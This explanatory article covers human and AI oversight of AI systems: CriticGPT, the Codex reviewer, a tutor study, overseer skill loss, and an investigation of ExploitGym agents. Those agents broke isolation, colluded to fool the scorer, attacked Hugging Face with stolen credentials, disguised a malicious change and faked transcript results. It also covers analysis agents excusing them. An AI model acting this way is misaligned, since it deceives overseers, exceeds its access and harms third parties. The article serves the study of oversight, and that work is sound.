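CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code without help. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program, so haste doesn't explain the result. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries the code used.

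But CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. The two tendencies were linked, because a critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for a program and keeping the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + w × number of problems highlighted

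A larger w favours longer lists, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best for the people who would use the critiques.

They also tested people and CriticGPT together, by giving contractors a review form that already contained the model's comments. These reviews covered far more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, and about as many as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by people alone. The contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, so they helped more by removing the model's mistakes than by finding new problems.

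In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases agreed that the answer had a substantial fault. Without critiques, second contractors found a substantial fault in only 6 percent of answers rated flawless. The difference somewhat overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24 percent comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a confident critique may have persuaded some contractors of a fault that wasn't there.

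### Missing some bugs so that people read the comments

By late 2025, OpenAI had a successor in daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer built into Codex, the company's coding agent. It can read the whole project and run the code, while CriticGPT saw one short program. The researchers deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to keep false alarms rare, on the grounds that programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want to maximise the following value for each comment:

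P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

P(right) is the chance that the comment is right, and P(wrong) is the chance that it is wrong. Suppose programmers submit 100 changes, 20 of which contain one serious bug each. Checking a comment takes 10 minutes, catching a bug saves two hours of later repairs, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. The counts below are invented.

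| | Cautious reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 15 | 90 |
| Bugs caught | 12 | 18 |
| False alarms | 3 | 72 |
| Bugs missed | 8 | 2 |
| Net time saved | 21 hours 15 minutes | 15 hours |

The cautious reviewer saves a net 12 × 120 − 15 × 10 − 3 × 5 = 1,275 minutes. The thorough reviewer catches six more bugs, but programmers have to read 75 more comments to find them, and on average each of those comments takes five minutes more than it saves.

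This assumes that programmers check every comment. Four out of five of the thorough reviewer's comments are wrong, so programmers might soon start ignoring most of them. If they checked one in three at random, they would catch only 6 bugs, half as many as with the cautious reviewer, so more bugs would remain in the finished software even though the thorough reviewer finds more.

The right balance depends on the stakes. If programmers did read everything, the thorough reviewer would save more time overall if each bug it caught saved more than about three hours. For a bug that could leak customers' records, 72 false alarms may be acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues let users change the setting for each project. For automatic checks during training, where no programmer has to read the alarms, they recommend putting catching more bugs ahead of avoiding false alarms.

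In practice, programmers changed the code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53 percent for code changes written by people and 46 percent for those written entirely by Codex. This measure is useful because it records what programmers did, whereas the reported figure of 80 percent positive reactions covers only those who chose to react. But it doesn't measure how many comments were correct, since a programmer may change sound code to satisfy a mistaken comment or dismiss a correct one.

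It is easy to dismiss a correct comment. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong and she found that it was right only after studying it closely for an hour. A comment may take seconds to read but an hour to check. If every check took that long, the thorough reviewer in the example would take up far more time than it saved, and the cautious one would still be the better of the two.

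The 52.7 percent also leaves out bugs the reviewer didn't comment on. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz said in her talk that some people had already begun to do so. In the example, if each comment concerns a different change, the cautious reviewer makes no comment on 85 changes, 8 of which contain a serious bug. A clean review thus usefully reduces the chance of a bug from 20 percent to about 9. But suppose the programmer would have caught half of the bugs by reading the code herself. If her misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, together they catch 16 of the 20 bugs when she still reads the code, but only 12 when she relies on the clean review.

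When Codex writes the code, the reviewer may be more likely to miss the same errors as the writer, because both use the same underlying model. OpenAI takes the similar response rates for human and Codex changes as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's code. It also reports fewer follow-up fixes after changes go live, but gives no numbers. Neither measure would detect undiscovered bugs.

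### Three months of reading chats

Most of these studies lasted hours, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for a three-month university term. The tutors taught statistics, and part of their job was to oversee an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each week they read at least five anonymised conversations and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

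The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the assistant's instructions changed only once, in week nine. One tutor objected less to the time the task took than to spending it "for the wrong reasons". The tutors mentioned the task less in their meetings as the term went on.

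In week nine, the researchers also added features to the interface. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page where they could share odd cases. A private inbox with comments on their feedback also helped, though they wanted comments more often. Most reported feeling more competent afterwards, but they still doubted that their work mattered.

The tutors gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how much help the assistant should give, one problem unrelated to the interface. An explanation can show a reviewer what the assistant did, but somebody has to set the standard for judging it.

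Eight people are too few for firm conclusions, and they used the new features for only about three weeks. Faas and colleagues also studied how the work felt to the tutors, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The popular filter might make oversight worse, since tutors who pick the most interesting conversations may never see a routine error that affects dozens of dull ones. An organisation could let reviewers choose some cases and assign the rest at random.

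### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Loss of skill would be a more lasting problem than boredom, which might pass with a change of task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but she must still take over when something unusual goes wrong. A programmer who approves an agent's code all day writes less herself, and may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to notice when the code is wrong.

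Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could affect the AI systems:

1. A tired overseer approves quickly.
2. Developers record her approvals as successes and use them in training.
3. Training favours whatever gets quick approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
4. The next overseer finds even less reason to stop and check.

They present this loop as a risk but don't measure it. Steps 2 and 3 are plausible because evaluators came to accept more wrong programs in the experiments on training with human approval.

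The evidence for skill loss among overseers is indirect. The paper draws on studies of other automated work, studies of essay writing with language models, and developers' self-reports. None of these followed people who oversee agents long enough to measure a change in their skill. *Looks Fine to Me* does support part of the argument, that overseers need the underlying skill. Python beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

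That last result also bears on an objection Mitchell and colleagues consider, that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise a series of actions while an agent works, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to form stable habits. The reply is reasonable but doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users behave differently from new ones, though nobody yet knows whether they catch more problems.

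Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations work only on people who still have the attention and knowledge to use them, so they only partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. A better permission prompt would not shorten a ten-hour shift, for example. The Codex reviewer is evidence for both sides, because it finds bugs that people miss but also gives them a reason to stop looking.

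A more radical objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such AI, that laws require oversight now, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if tired people prefer fluent, agreeable answers. These points answer the case for dropping oversight today, but they leave open whether a person should approve every routine command. The 13.6 percent figure suggests that approving every command offers little protection.

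Their own proposals include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and asking overseers to record a view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether an overseer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did this safely by changing only the text on the screen, and an employer could do the same. Suppose a programmer answers 100 prompts a day, one of which contains a planted error. After 20 working days, her employer would know whether she had caught 3 of the 20 errors or 17, something it couldn't learn from her approval rate. Telling her the result would also give her the feedback that the tutors lacked. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and managers could use them to rate staff. People who know their job depends on the score may learn to spot planted errors rather than real dangers.

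## Three investigators and a thousand transcripts after the Hugging Face incident

An incident investigator has more time than a programmer judging one short command at a permission prompt, but may have to find out what hundreds of agents did over several days. Three researchers took on such a job in the summer of 2026, and they had so much to read that AI agents did most of it.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

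The researchers published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did and in what order, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal anything.

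### What three people could read in six days

The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the last visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning text, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. OpenAI let the team use its models for free, and they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

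Suppose each investigator worked ten hours a day and did nothing but read, which gives 180 hours in total. At 238 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token, they would have made little progress. (A year here is 2,000 working hours.)

| Length of each transcript | Time to read one | Transcripts read in 180 hours | Time for one person to read all 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 53 hours | 3.4 | 34 years |
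| 3 million tokens | 158 hours | 1.1 | 102 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because code is slower to read and the team also had to interview nine OpenAI researchers. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. This estimate is probably too low, because it implies about a million tokens per transcript.

The messages were shorter, but there were about 63,000 of them, not counting files. At ten seconds each, they would have taken 175 hours.

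### How the AI agents divided up the reading

The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed the agents to process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, they could in principle read 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each in about ten minutes.

But Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, points out that a single agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the material. An agent in charge of a question therefore often handed parts of it to other agents, which could do the same in turn. Much of the work followed this pattern:

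1. The team chose a type of behaviour to look for, such as attempts to deceive people.
2. Sol went through every transcript in stretches short enough to process at once. In each stretch, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It looked up some of the originals, and sometimes told another agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
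4. The analysis agent wrote one or more documents on how common the behaviour was, with the most striking examples.
5. The investigators read some of these documents and looked at selected passages from the transcripts.

The team ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set. They also read many messages and some randomly chosen passages themselves, but analysis agents had picked out most of the transcript passages they read.

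Each layer of summary can lose details. If a detail has an 80 percent chance of surviving each summary, its chance of reaching a person after three layers is 0.8³, or 51 percent. The real rates are unknown and would differ between dramatic and dull events.

### A thousand pages of answers

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take one person 35 hours to read, about a fifth of the team's 180 hours. The analysis was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had little time to read the final results of three of the twelve sweeps.

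Some of the analysis was also wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. Many claims from an open-ended search for anything interesting also did not hold up. Wijk and colleagues considered the agents' judgment and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers.

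The errors people eventually caught are probably the easier ones. A chart with missing data may look odd, and anyone with both sets of transcripts can check whether a reported difference between them is real. It is harder to notice when a factually accurate summary emphasizes the wrong things.

In one example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository. It gave the change a bland description that made it look like routine diagnostics. When an analysis agent wrote up the episode, it didn't clearly state that this behavior was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call the write-up substantially misleading.

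They then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It replied that the first analysis agent might have overstated the behaviour's seriousness, because the agent under review had received approval from "the board" and may have thought the repository's owner approved too. The board was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

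The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A transcript contains the agent's own reasons for everything it did, so a summary that follows the text closely can easily become a defence of the agent. A second opinion from Sol is likely to have the same bias as the first, much as a code reviewer built on the same model as the code's writer is likely to share the writer's bias, and in this case the second reading was even more lenient.

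### Why the team couldn't simply look at the originals

The team tried to check the summaries behind their most important claims against the transcripts, but a passage of a transcript often meant little by itself. For example, the first message on the board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". To understand it, a reader has to know that the middle part identifies the sender's task. "No consumer" means that the program throws away the output the agent needed, so the task can't be solved as intended. The agent had worked this out over the previous seven hours, and the explanation was in its transcript.

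In Miller's terms, the agents could read the message as a few chunks, while the investigators saw a string of unfamiliar parts and misread some of them. For example, they first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to a later agent that had taken on the same task and assigned work to many others.

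Checking what a sweep found is also much easier than checking what it missed. One sweep searched for agents that had considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. It returned ten cases. Between three and six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. A person can read ten passages and discard the false ones, but to find missed cases she would have to read the transcripts the sweep didn't flag.

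A random sample helps with one of these problems but not the other. If a person checks n randomly chosen classifications and finds no mistakes, the highest error rate p that is still plausible (at 95 percent confidence) is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 ÷ n

So 30 correct classifications would rule out an error rate much above 10 percent. If each required her to read 20,000 tokens of context, the check would take about 32 hours, which is slow but possible. Rare omissions are much harder to catch. Suppose a sweep missed a behaviour that occurred in three of the 1,300 transcripts. Reading 30 randomly chosen transcripts in full, at a million tokens each, would take her almost 1,600 hours and give her only a 7 percent chance of coming across any of the three.

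One of the investigation's main findings was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, not to steal answers. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. It classified about 60 percent as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to inspect these classifications in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Even a limited check would have been useful. The passages they quote support the general conclusion, but the 60 percent is only a rough estimate.

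### Two checks with a right answer

The team did much better when they could compare the AI's work with something independent of it. They first used such a comparison to check whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 random messages from the message board and had an analysis agent search for the exact point in a transcript where each one was written.

On the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, the check exposed a serious gap. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent could find the sender of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts for the third visit. With that set, a new sample of 100 messages gave these results:

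| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 successes in 100 could plausibly occur with a true share as low as 94.6 percent. They estimated that their transcripts recorded a little over 90 percent of the activity, because many had gaps.

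An AI agent did this tracing too, but its errors here are easier to detect than errors in a summary of motives. Investigators can confirm a correct match by finding the message in the action that wrote it. Missing a match is the safer mistake because it makes the collection look less complete than it is.

The second check tested the team's timeline. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the team and their agents had to reconstruct the order of events. They found places where an agent in the transcripts had happened to see the time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The reconstruction was right to within seconds for the ten where the agent had seen the time, and to within minutes for the ten whose times had been estimated.

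They also hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test favours the busy parts of a transcript, where known times are close together, so the team warns that estimates elsewhere may be wrong by hours.

Both checks took little of the investigators' own reading time, and the first changed the outcome. According to Greenblatt, they learned about the most important coordinating agent, the main joint projects and the tampering with transcripts only after they received the larger set. Cotra (2026) writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that they discovered the tampering on the second-to-last day. Neither check tested whether the analysis agents had understood what they read, so the agents could still have summarised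 a complete and correctly dated set of transcripts badly.

### Whether the analysis model could have lied

So far, the errors look like ordinary mistakes, but the investigators could not rule out deliberate ones. Sol, the model they used for the analysis, also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model accounted for nearly all the rest. In the transcripts, copies of Sol had cooperated with other agents on activity they knew to be unwanted. The investigators worried that reading about this might make an analysis agent more likely to side with the agents it was studying.

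The investigators noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught one. For example, Sol's sweep for deception found that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, which is reassuring, but Sol's own honesty is in question. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, and their separate monitoring, which was still under way, had found nothing notable.

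The novelist Robin Sloan, in *digital pantograph*, points out that a sneaky model could report that it had read everything and found nothing. He adds that even an honest model answers only the questions it is given, while a person who reads the documents also comes away with new ones. For example, an early sweep for deception missed the tampering, perhaps because the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The team discovered it in follow-up work and only then ran a sweep for it.

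That sweep found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had faked a command's result. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The sweep missed some obvious cases, and more careful tampering would have been harder to see. A person who checked the faked parts of the original transcripts would have been misled as well.

An investigator could test an analysis model by planting invented episodes in some transcripts and counting how many it reported. This would measure accidental omissions better than honesty, because a deceptive model might report only the episodes it recognised as planted. A second model from another company would also help, because it would be less likely to share the first one's bias, though it might have its own.

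### Compared with having no AI at all

Despite these problems, the investigators say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI, and the reading times support this. They got somewhat better results when they changed their prompts to ask the agents to set out the argument and evidence for important claims clearly enough for a person to check. The better fact-checking aids similarly gave readers quotations to compare with a claim. By the end, Greenblatt thought the investigators had the overall story and a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned on several important topics, but he was less satisfied with their grasp of exactly what had happened.

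Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) concludes that AI may be becoming too complex for people to audit directly. In this case, the amount of text was at least as great an obstacle as its complexity. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, a hundred people could have read them all in about four months. But each would have read only 13, so human investigators would also have depended on summaries, written by one another. Wijk and colleagues do think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

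Albergotti goes further and argues that the incident tested the idea of using AI to counter rogue AI, and that the idea fell short. That is a lot to conclude from three people working for six days, mostly with one model. They also worked under limits that had nothing to do with AI's abilities. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators could not question the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI also let them publish only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, so the public has to rely on paraphrases for the rest.

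Greenblatt concludes that AI's ability to pursue large, unwanted goals is growing faster than people's ability to understand what it is doing, even with AI's help. One investigation can't establish a trend, but he lists several ways this case was easier than later ones may be. The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, most of which people could follow with enough context. They weren't generally much more capable than people, and there were far fewer of them than a company run by agents might have. The investigators also had no strong reason to think their analysis model would try to sabotage the work.
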